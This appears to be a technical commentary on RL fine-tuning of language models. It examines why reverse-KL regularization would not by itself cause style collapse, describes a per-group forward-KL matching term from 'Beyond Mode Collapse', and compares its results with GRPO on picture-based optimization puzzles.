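The reverse-KL target doesn't explain this collapse if the styles are about equally good. Suppose two styles are equally likely at first, and one is right 80% of the time and the other 75%. With a small β, the target removes the wrong answers and leaves odds of 80 to 75 between the styles. But if the model can only change how often it uses each style, not how accurate each one is, the 0.05 gap in reward produces odds of about 148 to 1 for the better style at the study's KL weight of 0.01. The collapse therefore probably reflects the model's limits or the path of training.

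*Beyond Mode Collapse* approximates forward KL within each group of sampled answers. It gives each answer a target share proportional to e^(r/α), where r is its reward, and adds a loss that moves the policy's relative probabilities towards those shares. With α = 1, four answers with rewards of 1, 1, 0.5 and 0 get shares of 34%, 34%, 20% and 12%. The term keeps the policy from dropping one of the two good answers, but it also gives a 12% share to the answer with zero reward, so it works best alongside ordinary reward maximization.

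The researchers tested this on optimization puzzles presented as pictures and scored each solution against one from a conventional solver. GRPO reached 38.4%, the matching term alone 38.5%, and the two together 43.1%. The paper's ablation lists 43.9% for the combination, but that figure matches the combination's result on the text version of the puzzles. The combined method has two settings that GRPO lacks, so it has more room for tuning, but its performance declined only slightly when either setting was outside its best range.
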